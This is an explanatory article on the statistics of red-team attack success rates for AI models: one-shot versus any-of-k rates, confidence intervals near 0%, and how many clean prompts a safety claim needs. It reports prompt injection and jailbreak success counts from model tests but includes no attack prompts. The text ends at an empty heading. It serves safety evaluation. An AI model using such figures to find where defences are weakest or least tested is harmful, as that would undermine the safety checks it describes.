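# Statistical uncertainty in red-team results based on few harmful goals

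## What a red-team success rate estimates

Red teaming an AI model means attacking it to find out whether it will give help or take actions that its developer forbids. The practice began as a search for examples, and for that purpose one transcript of a model explaining how to build a bomb is enough. Many red teams now also publish an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025), people use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, that a fix worked, or that one attack is stronger than another.

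A red-team success rate is usually calculated from a few dozen to a few hundred harmful requests, and models often respond differently when the same request is repeated. A second team that ran the same test with other requests of the same kind would therefore get a somewhat different rate. Statistical methods can estimate how large the difference is likely to be, but only after someone has defined the quantity that the rate is meant to estimate.

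### Fifty goals, ten attempts each

A *goal* is one harmful request or behaviour that the red team tries to make the model carry out. An *attempt* is one try at one goal. It produces one response, or one run if the model is an agent with tools. A *judge* decides whether the attempt succeeded. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for refusal phrases, or another model with written scoring instructions.

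Suppose a red team chooses 50 goals and makes 10 attempts on each, for 500 attempts in all, and the judge marks 25 attempts as successes. One goal has eight successes, another has four, another has three, three have two each, and four have one each. Every attempt on the other 40 goals fails. These figures are invented, but the design is ordinary. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the safety and capability report) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model describes running 61 malicious coding requests ten times each.

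These results give two attack success rates. The *one-shot rate* is the chance that a single attempt on a goal succeeds, averaged over goals. Here, 25 of 500 attempts succeeded, so the rate is 5%. The *any-of-k rate* is the share of goals on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Here, k is 10 and at least one attempt succeeded on 10 of the 50 goals, so the rate is 20%. An operator who expects a thousand people to make one such request each needs the one-shot rate, and should expect about 50 successes. Someone worried about an attacker who will try every request ten times needs the any-of-10 rate. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "attack success rate: 5%" cannot tell which rate it is.

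Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded in its prompt injection tests and the share of scenarios with at least one success. In a browser test with the extra safeguards off, ten attempts on each of 110 scenarios produced 29 successes. That is 2.64% of attempts, but 10 scenarios (9%) had at least one success. In a coding test with 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and 31 scenarios (77.5%) had at least one success.

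The choice of rate can change which model looks safer. Anthropic's computer-use test had 14 scenarios, again with 200 attempts on each. Attacks succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five of 2,800 against Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5.1 did better by the one-shot rate. But the two successes against Fable 5.1 were in different scenarios, while all five against Opus 5 were in the same one, so Opus 5 did better by the any-of-200 rate. Anthropic attributes the difference in successful attempts to noise, which is the only reasonable explanation with counts this small.

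If attempts on a goal are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that when p = 1%, the chance of a success rises to about 60% over 90 attempts, although no single attempt has become more effective. They also warn that the formula does not generally work when p is an average over different goals. In the 50-goal example, if p were 5% on every goal, ten attempts would produce at least one success on 40% of goals. The red team saw 20%, because most of the successes came from a few weak goals, and a goal with eight successes still counts once. Converting a one-shot rate into an any-of-k rate therefore requires the results for each goal.

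The measured success rate can depend heavily on how many responses are sampled per request. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, with the wording unchanged, to Llama 2-7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. Their model judge found no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it found at least one success for half of the requests.

### Estimate and estimand

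People usually use a success rate computed from 500 responses to learn about more than those responses. Statisticians call the figure computed from the data the *estimate* and the quantity it approximates the *estimand*. Chouldechova and colleagues introduce the distinction with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on standard care. Those percentages accurately describe the patients in the trial. Saying that other patients would also do better is an inference about a wider population. Calling the treatment "superior" also requires a judgement that three-year survival is what matters, whatever the side effects or the cost. Saying that "model A is safer than model B" likewise involves both an inference and a judgement, usually unstated.

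In their account, a red-team success rate estimates an *attack success probability*, which has a definite value only once someone has fixed three things:

- the success criterion, which states what kinds of response count as harmful (the judge is a stand-in for it, and may apply it badly);
- the goal distribution, which states which harmful requests are of interest and how much weight each one carries;
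- the attack conditions, such as what the attacker knows, what they may change and how much they may spend.

There remains the rule for turning attempts into a rate. Write p for the chance that one attempt on a given goal meets the criterion under those conditions, and E for the average over the goal distribution. Then:

one-shot rate = E[p]

any-of-k rate = E[1 − (1 − p)^k]

The any-of-k formula assumes independent attempts under the same conditions, so it does not apply to an attacker who learns from each failure. The per-attempt and any-of-k success rates are different estimands, so comparing an estimate of one with an estimate of the other is not useful.

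Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known study of attacks on Llama 2-13B compared success rates measured in different ways. The study reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. For its own method, it counted a goal as achieved if the most promising of 392 responses passed the judge, but it used only one response per goal for the rival. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

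To see how much the way of counting successes mattered, they reran the method on 100 goals, with 49 settings of the model's randomness and 49 responses per goal at each setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the share of goals with at least one success in 49 tries rose with randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many goals but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above, which was enough to give those goals a good chance of at least one success in 49 tries. Comparing only single-try rates would mostly not have shown this gain from combining random settings with many tries.

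### Listed goals and the population of goals

The choice of goal distribution has a large effect on uncertainty. A red team may care only about its 50 goals, or it may use them to represent a much larger population of harmful requests.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those. The red-team counterparts are the success rate on the listed goals and the success rate on the population of goals. In the 50-goal example, the natural estimate of the one-shot rate is 5% for both, but the estimate is much less certain for the population.

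Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, bases the whole analysis on the wider target by assuming that an evaluation's questions are random draws from an infinite, unseen population. Under that assumption, the score gives information about an underlying skill as well as about the questions asked. Most everyday claims about red-team results need the same assumption, as the following table shows.

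| Claim | Rate it needs | Goals it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| "Since the fix, attacks succeed less often on our test list" | Either, computed the same way before and after | Listed goals |
| "A single harmful request to this model succeeds 5% of the time" | One-shot | Population |
| "An attacker with ten tries gets through on one request in five" | Any-of-10 | Population |
| "Model A is safer than model B" | The same rate for both models | Population |
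| "This attack is stronger than that one" | The same rate, with the same k | Population |
| "The model can produce this harmful content" | None; one confirmed success is enough | The one goal |

The assumption of a random draw is the weak point, because red teams seldom sample their goals at random. Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of the public list AdvBench that earlier researchers had chosen to avoid near-duplicates, and they decline to generalize to a broader range of harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues contrast goals taken from real users' harmful requests, where the population is clear, with lists that reflect their compilers' rules of thumb. For a compiled list, the population is at best the requests that the same people might equally well have written. The uncertainty in the success rate for that population is still worth reporting, because it shows how much the rate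 might change if those people wrote another 50 requests, but it does not support claims about what users will actually ask.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

If the red team repeated its study many times, each time with 50 new goals from the same population and ten new attempts on each, the measured success rates would scatter around the true one. The *standard error* measures the typical size of that scatter, and statisticians can estimate it from a single study. Miller's method for repeated answers scores each goal by its share of successful attempts (0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and so on down to 0). The standard error is the standard deviation of the 50 scores divided by the square root of 50. In the example the standard deviation is 13.7 percentage points, so the standard error is 1.9 points.

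A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives 1.2% to 8.8%. Across many repeated studies, about 95 in 100 such intervals should contain the true rate. The 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains it. The formula is an approximation that suits large samples, and it is already less reliable for a rate of 5% on 50 goals. For the any-of-10 rate, each goal's score is either 0 or 1, so the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, and the interval runs from 9% to 31%.

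If only the listed goals matter, the imagined repetitions use the same 50 goals, and only the model's responses vary. The variance of each goal's success rate is estimated as s(1 − s)/9, where s is the share of attempts that succeeded and 9 is one less than the number of attempts. Dividing the square root of the sum of these 50 variances by 50 gives the standard error. It falls to 0.8 percentage points, and the interval narrows to between 3.4% and 6.6%. The interval for the population is more than twice as wide because it also accounts for chance in which goals were selected.

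The gap affects conclusions as well as the widths of confidence intervals. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but not in generalized accuracy. A red team in that position could fairly say that one model did better on its list of goals, but not yet that the model is safer.

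How a red team should spend its budget depends on where the variance in its score comes from. Miller splits this variance (the square of the standard error) into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers. More answers per question reduce only the second part. In the 50-goal example, the choice of goals accounts for about 83% of the variance. Unlimited attempts on the same 50 goals would reduce the standard error only from 1.9 points to 1.8, while adding another 50 goals with ten attempts each would reduce it to about 1.4. Miller also rules out treating all the answers as independent draws. Doing so with the 500 attempts would give a standard error of 1.0 point, about half the proper figure, and an interval that is much too narrow.

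These intervals cover only sampling error, which is chance variation in the draw of goals and in the model's responses. They don't account for mistakes by the judge, a list of goals that doesn't represent the intended population, or test conditions unlike real use. If any of these biases the estimate, collecting more data only narrows the interval around the wrong value. In Nguyen and colleagues' test with 100 responses per request, the model judge gave a success rate of 50% of goals, with an interval of roughly 36% to 64%. A judge that checked only for refusal phrases gave a rate of 100% for the same 50 goals, which is far outside that interval.

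## Calculation and simulation: intervals for rates near 0% and 100%

The textbook interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, is least reliable when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. A red team can easily get a result near these extremes, since a well-defended model may refuse every request and a strong attack may succeed on every goal. Statisticians developed better intervals for these cases in the 1920s and 1930s, and later studies have compared them by exact calculation and by simulation.

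The simplest design to analyse has one attempt per goal. Suppose a red team draws n goals at random from the population and x attempts succeed. Although goals differ in difficulty, a single attempt on a randomly drawn goal always has the same chance of success, the one-shot rate p, so x follows a binomial distribution. Binomial methods also work for an any-of-k rate, because each goal then gives a single yes or no. They don't work directly for 500 attempts on 50 goals, because attempts on the same goal tend to have similar outcomes.

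### Zero-width and negative intervals

Write p̂ for the observed rate, x/n. With one attempt per goal, the textbook interval is:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

If no attempt succeeds on 50 goals, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Read literally, this means that 50 failures prove the attack can never succeed. If all 50 attempts succeed, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which is equally absurd. One success in 50 gives an interval from −1.9% to 5.9%, although a rate cannot be negative.

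Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real evaluations of language models. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15, some models' textbook intervals had zero width and others extended past 0% or 100%. The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the averages of large samples follow a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. With 50 goals and a true rate of 2%, the distribution of results is far from bell-shaped, because more than a third of studies would find no successes, the lowest possible result.

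A zero-width interval can be misleading, as Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2-7B shows. Their model judge found no successes with one response per request, so the textbook interval for the one-shot rate would be 0% to 0%. But 100 responses per request produced some successes, so the true one-shot rate was above zero unless the sampling settings differed between the two runs.

The *bootstrap* is a popular alternative that needs no formula. A computer draws 50 outcomes at random from the 50 observed ones, with replacement, so some outcomes can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the success rate in this artificial sample, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. If the red team had no successes, every artificial sample also has none, and the interval again has zero width. With one success in 50, the bootstrap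 interval runs from 0% to 6%. It avoids negative rates, but its upper end is almost the same as the textbook interval's and much too low, judging by the better methods.

### The upper bound after a clean result

A *clean result* is a test in which no attempt succeeded. It is evidence against any true success rate at which it would be unlikely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. With 50 goals and a true rate of 10%, that chance is 0.5%, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate as high as 10%. If the true rate is 2%, the chance is 36%, so a clean result is compatible with that rate.

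The *one-sided 95% upper bound* is the rate at which a clean result would have a chance of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no attack succeeds on any of 50 goals, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 5.8%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such studies would find no successes.

The bound has an approximation that is easy to remember. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, and for 50 goals it gives 6%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. They wanted doctors to remember it when reading a published complication rate of zero, or after performing a procedure without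 a disaster so far. The rule always gives a slightly higher figure than the exact formula, so it errs on the side of caution.

Under this rule, the bound falls slowly as clean results accumulate. Halving it takes twice as many goals, and bringing it below 1% takes 299 goals with no successes.

The derivation treats the goals as random draws, but the bound also holds for the listed goals alone. If goal i has success probability p_i, the chance of a clean result is the product of the (1 − p_i) terms. That product is never larger than (1 − p)^n, where p is the average of the p_i, because a geometric mean cannot exceed an arithmetic mean. A red team describing only its own 50 goals can therefore use the same 5.8% bound if the attempts on different goals are independent.

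### One-sided and two-sided limits

A one-sided bound allows a 5% chance of error in one direction, here that the true rate is above the bound. A two-sided interval also has a lower limit, and usually splits the 5% into 2.5% at each end. When no attack succeeds on any of n goals, the upper limit p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, which gives 7.1% for 50 goals. The corresponding shortcut is 3.7/n.

For the same 50 failures, a red team could correctly report a 95% upper limit of either 5.8% (one-sided) or 7.1% (two-sided). If two developers get this result and one publishes the one-sided limit while the other publishes the two-sided limit, the first developer's model will look safer only because of the convention. Red teams should state which kind of limit they use.

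A team also has to choose between one-sided and two-sided limits before it sees the results. A team that normally reports two-sided 95% intervals might switch to the one-sided upper limit, which is lower, when there are no successes, because the lower limit is then zero anyway. It would then allow a 5% chance of error at the upper end in those studies and 2.5% at the lower end in the others, and its guaranteed confidence level would drop from 95% to 92.5%.

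The bounds for a 100% success rate mirror those for a 0% rate, because swapping the labels "success" and "failure" doesn't change the calculation. If an attack succeeds on 50 of 50 goals, the one-sided lower bound is 94.2% and the two-sided lower limit is 92.9%. Despite its reported 100% success rate, the attack could therefore fail about one time in fourteen.

| Goals tested | No successes: one-sided upper bound | No successes: rule of three | No successes: two-sided upper limit | All successes: two-sided lower limit |
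|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 30.8% | 69.2% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 16.8% | 83.2% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 7.1% | 92.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

A model that complies with none of ten harmful goals in a test could still comply with almost a third of harmful requests overall. Many results tables divide their goals into categories of about ten, so a row of zeros is weak evidence of safety.

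### Clopper-Pearson, Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The two-sided limits in the table are a special case of the *Clopper-Pearson interval*, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The interval contains every value of p that the observed count does not rule out, by the same reasoning as for a clean result. With x successes in n attempts, the limits solve two equations:

upper limit: the chance of x or fewer successes = 0.025

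lower limit: the chance of x or more successes = 0.025

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) gives the limits of the exact 95% interval as quantiles of the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If B(q; a, b) is the point below which a fraction q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies, the interval for x successes in n attempts runs from B(0.025; x, n − x + 1) to B(0.975; x + 1, n − x). Most statistical software can compute it. With no successes, the interval runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/n). With n successes, it runs from 0.025^(1/n) to 1. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a normal approximation.

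Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but corrects the standard error. The textbook formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate p̂, which is why it gives zero after a clean result. Wilson instead asked which true rates p lie within 1.96 of *their own* standard errors from the observed rate:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p. With z = 1.96, the solutions are:

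(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)

Since z² is about 4, the centre of the interval is roughly the rate the red team would have seen with two more successes and two more failures. This moves the centre away from 0% or 100%, and the limits never fall outside that range. If the red team has no successes, the interval runs from zero to z²/(n + z²), which is 3.84/53.84, or 7.1%, for 50 goals.

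A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing what someone believes about the rate before the test. The *uniform prior* treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After x successes in n attempts, Bayes' theorem turns this prior into a Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x) distribution, and the interval contains the middle 95% of that distribution. For 0 successes in 50 attempts, it runs from 0.05% to 7.0%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, which is not what a confidence interval means.

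The Bayesian and Clopper-Pearson methods are closely related. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the data, and Thulin notes that the Clopper-Pearson limits are essentially the Bayesian limits without this extra information. With zero successes on 50 goals, the Bayesian upper limit equals the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for zero successes on 51 goals.

| Method (95%, two-sided) | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
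|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | −1.9% to 5.9% | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 6% | 100% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 7.1% | 0.05% to 10.6% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.05% to 7.0% | 0.5% to 10.4% | 93.0% to 99.95% |

The last three methods give similar intervals even though they are based on different principles. With one success in 50, their upper limits are all above 10%, while the textbook and bootstrap limits are about 6%.

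The choice of method matters less for rates further from 0% and 100%. For the any-of-10 rate of 20% in the invented 50-goal example, the textbook interval is 9% to 31%, Wilson's is 11% to 33%, and Clopper-Pearson's is 10% to 34%.

### How often each interval contains the true rate

*Coverage* is the share of repeated studies in which a method's interval contains the true rate. With one attempt per goal, coverage is exactly the sum of the binomial probabilities of all results whose intervals contain the true rate. The next table gives coverage for 50 goals.

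| True rate | Textbook | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 91% | 91% | 99% |
| 2% | 64% | 92% | 92% | 98% |
| 5% | 92% | 96% | 96% | 99% |
| 10% | 88% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The textbook interval does so badly at a true rate of 1% because 61% of studies record no successes, and each of those studies produces the interval 0% to 0%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) points out that for any fixed number of attempts, coverage falls towards zero as the true rate approaches 0% or 100%. The interval therefore misses the true rate most often for the models with the lowest success rates.

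Adding attempts can lower the coverage of the textbook interval. Brown and colleagues calculated that at a true rate of 0.5%, coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 attempts and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from studies with exactly one success, which make up about 15% of all studies at that size. The upper end of their interval is just above 0.5% with 591 attempts and just below it with 592, so all of these studies now miss the true rate. Sudden drops also occur at less extreme rates. With 100 attempts, coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%.

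Many statistics textbooks allow the formula only when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues show that even in very large samples, coverage can be as low as 87.5% with a minimum of 5 and 92.6% with a minimum of 10. The conditions are also impossible to check, because they depend on the true rate, which is unknown.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods in simulations that imitated language-model evaluations. They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate they generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in total. They then calculated intervals by each method and measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true rate. Repeating the experiment five times with different random numbers changed coverage by only about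 a tenth of a percentage point.

With 100 questions, the nominal 95% textbook intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The shortfall was larger in smaller datasets, and the bootstrap also fell short. Both methods produced wider intervals than necessary for the coverage they achieved. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had coverage close to the stated level at all four dataset sizes. The Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider and contained the true rate more often than stated.

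Bowyer and colleagues averaged coverage over true rates from the whole range, most of them far from the extremes, so the average of 92.5% does not show how poorly the textbook interval performs near 0% and 100%. At a true rate of 1%, its coverage with 100 goals is only about 63%. They also drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method uses as its prior. This guarantees the right average coverage for a Bayesian interval, but not for Wilson's, so the Bayesian interval's success mainly confirms that the calculation was correct.

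*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) instead held the true rate fixed, at values from 50% to 95%, and varied the sample size from 10 to 250. At the higher rates, with fewer than 50 observations, the textbook interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. The bootstrap was also unreliable, but adding one invented success and one invented failure before resampling raised its coverage to at least 95% in every condition. Because the methods treat success and failure alike, the results for 95% also apply to a red-team rate of 5%.

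### Choosing between the intervals

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations, though they accept that the textbook interval works when a benchmark has thousands of questions. They argue that the alternatives take one or two lines of code and do no worse in large samples and much better in small ones, so nobody needs to decide whether a sample is "large enough". Brown and colleagues' results support this last point, because no single number of attempts makes the textbook interval reliable for every true rate. Bayesian methods also extend to more complicated designs, such as clustered questions, for which a ready-made formula may not exist.

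D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, adopted Wilson's interval for repeated runs of computer-using AI agents because the textbook interval has no width when an agent always fails or always succeeds. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) recommends an adjusted version of Wilson's interval, especially for small samples and rates near 0% or 100%. Anglin prefers Alan Agresti and Brent Coull's simplified version of Wilson's interval, which adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the textbook formula. It is easy to calculate by hand, but for 0 out of 50 it gives −1.3% to 8.7%, so the lower end has to be cut off at zero and the upper end is rather high.

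The Clopper-Pearson interval has the advantage that its coverage is never below 95%, whatever the true rate. The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall short at particular rates, most severely near 0% and 100%. Brown and colleagues found that in large samples its coverage drops to 83.8% when the true rate is about 0.18/n, where n is the sample size. For 50 goals, that rate is 0.35%. Thulin calculated that for true rates between 1% and 99%, the Wilson interval's lowest coverage is about 93% with 250 attempts and still no higher than 94% with 2,000. Because of these shortfalls, some regulators require exact intervals such as Clopper-Pearson.

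Guaranteed coverage makes the Clopper-Pearson interval wider. Thulin shows that it is on average about 1/n wider than a Wilson interval, or two percentage points for 50 goals. At a true rate of 5%, it needs 329 goals to reach an average width of five percentage points, about 40 more goals than one common Bayesian interval needs. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" unless the user requires guaranteed coverage.

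This criticism doesn't apply to clean results, meaning those with no successes. For 0 out of 50, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 7.11% and the Wilson limit is 7.13%, so Clopper-Pearson's coverage guarantee doesn't make the interval wider. The dip in the Wilson interval's coverage near 0% comes from studies with one success, where the lower limit is slightly too high, and not from clean results. A red team that reports the upper limit of a two-sided interval after a clean result can use either method.

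The difference matters more for one-sided bounds, which are the natural choice for a safety threshold. Thulin omits the one-sided textbook and Wilson intervals from the comparison because earlier work had found that they perform very poorly. The exact bound is the right one for a rule such as releasing a model only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is below 5%. The exact method then requires 59 goals without a success. Wilson's method requires only 52, and a model with a true rate of 5% would pass that test 6.9% of the time, although the method should limit such errors to 5%.

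Thulin also argues that in most applications the statistical model is only an approximation, so any guarantee based on it is approximate too. But counts of successes and failures often follow the binomial distribution exactly, and when they do, a 95% guarantee actually holds. Red-team counts seldom follow it exactly, because few teams draw their goals at random.

### The choice of prior

People usually object to Bayesian intervals because they depend on the prior. Even the uniform prior, which sounds neutral, gives a 90% probability to success rates above 10%, which few people would believe about a model with strong safety training. Hundreds of successes and failures would outweigh any such assumption, but the prior still visibly affects the interval when the list of goals is short and no attack succeeds.

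*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* examines this situation, in which an event is possible but has not yet occurred, and argues that different supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%. In Brown and colleagues' tables, 0 successes out of 30 give an upper limit of 8.0% with the Jeffreys prior and 11.2% with the uniform prior. Brown and colleagues consider the Jeffreys limit too low in this case and suggest replacing it with the Clopper-Pearson limit of 11.6%.

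The paper recommends using an informative prior, which includes what people already know, and reporting the whole resulting distribution. It also warns that cautious upper bounds can mislead when used in later calculations. For example, an operator who multiplies a 7.1% upper bound by a million requests gets 71,000 successes, which is a worst case and a poor forecast.

But an informative prior can affect the interval more than the test does. Suppose a developer expects a success rate of about 1%, based on earlier models, and uses a Beta(1, 99) prior. After a clean result on 50 goals, the upper limit is 2.4% instead of 7.0%. The prior lowers the limit as much as 98 more clean attempts on the new model would. If the new model has a weakness that the earlier ones lacked, the interval will be much too low.

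Bowyer and colleagues defend the uniform prior because they want the benchmark results, rather than strong beliefs about how a model should perform, to determine the error bars. They accept that an informative prior can give narrower intervals, but choosing a good one requires knowledge that is usually missing or unreliable, and a poor choice introduces bias.

Three further versions of the simulation tested the effect of a wrong prior. The true rates clustered around 17% in one version, 50% in another and 83% in the third, while the Bayesian method still assumed that all rates were equally likely. Its intervals were too wide in the smallest datasets, but the problem faded quickly as the datasets grew. Their coverage was generally at least as high as that of the textbook method.

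These tests are enough to answer the objection for moderate rates. They provide less evidence about a model that complies with one request in a hundred, because almost none of the simulated rates were that low. The exact calculation for 50 goals provides some of the missing evidence. At a true rate of 1%, the uniform-prior interval has 91% coverage, the same as Wilson's. At true rates below 0.05%, its coverage is zero, because the interval starts at 0.05% even when no attack succeeds. Brown and colleagues fixed the same problem in the Jeffreys interval by setting the lower limit to zero whenever there are no successes, and the fix works equally well here.

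A red team can make the choice of prior matter much less by publishing the number of successes and the number of goals along with the interval. Readers who prefer another prior can then recalculate the interval. They can also use a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two possible rates explain the result and needs no prior.

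## Likelihood calculations: what a clean result says about rare harms

A confidence interval after a clean result gives the range of success rates that remain plausible. A release decision often depends on the narrower question of whether the model's rate is worrying or acceptable. The *likelihood ratio* suits that question because it compares just two rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses it to calculate how large a test must be before a clean result gives much evidence that the rate is acceptable.

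Write p1 for the worrying rate and p0 for the acceptable one. With n independent prompts, each a single attempt at a different goal, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p1)^n at the worrying rate and (1 − p0)^n at the acceptable rate. Dividing one by the other gives:

likelihood ratio of a clean result = [(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n

A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio.

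Kaur's main example is a list of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, with a worrying rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%. A model has a 59.4% chance of passing cleanly at the worrying rate and a 77.1% chance at the acceptable rate. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so a clean result is almost no evidence against the worrying rate. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still think the worrying one 44% likely after a clean result.

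With only 50 goals, the ratio for the same two rates is 0.975. But if the worrying rate is 10% and the acceptable rate is 5%, the ratio for a clean result on 50 goals is 0.067, which divides the odds of the worrying rate by about 15.

### How many clean prompts a claim needs

One standard limits the chance that a bad model passes, and it does not depend on the acceptable rate. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 299 prompts for a worrying rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. AdvBench has enough prompts for the 1% rate but far too few for the 0.1% rate. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce no harmful responses on that suite 12.2% of the time, and a model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce none 81.1% of the time.

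The other standard sets a target for the likelihood ratio, which Kaur derives from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two rates start out equally likely, a clean result must divide the odds of the worrying rate by at least 100 to justify release.

Kaur calculated the sample sizes for this standard by setting the acceptable rate at half the worrying rate, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. That suits a comparison between an old model and a new one, but for a release decision, "acceptable" may mean that the harm almost never happens. The table gives Kaur's figures and a recalculation with an acceptable rate near zero.

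| Requirement for a clean result | Acceptable rate | Worrying rate 1% | Worrying rate 0.1% | Worrying rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the odds by 2 | Half the worrying rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Divide the odds by 2 | Near zero | 69 | 693 | 6,932 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | Half the worrying rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | Near zero | 230 | 2,302 | 23,025 |
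| Divide the odds by 100 | Half the worrying rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | Near zero | 459 | 4,603 | 46,050 |
| Bad model passes less than 5% of the time | Any | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

For small rates, the number of prompts needed is roughly the target factor's logarithm divided by p1 − p0. The recalculation halves that number because lowering the acceptable rate, p0, from half the worrying rate, p1, to zero doubles the difference between them. More importantly, a harm ten times rarer still needs ten times as many prompts.

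The assumption of half the worrying rate also causes a practical problem. With 915 prompts and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, an acceptable model would pass cleanly only about 1% of the time. A clean result would be strong evidence, but hardly any acceptable model would produce one. If the acceptable rate is 0.01%, 459 prompts give almost the same strength of evidence and an acceptable model passes more than 95% of the time. A team that can tolerate a rate of 0.5% should plan for some failures and use the general ratio for x successes:

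(p1 / p0)^x × [(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^(n − x)

For very rare harms, the required list of prompts is too long to be practical. If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, and the acceptable rate is half the worrying one, then a clean result cannot halve the odds that a model has the worrying rate when that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. With an acceptable rate near zero, the limit is about 1 in 144,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular category of harm is this rare, but argues that developers should support safety claims about such categories with other kinds of evidence. Real lists also contain many prompts built from the same template. Outcomes within such a group tend to agree, so a bad model is more likely to pass cleanly than the formula suggests, and the list must be longer than calculated.

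### A clean result compared with one failure

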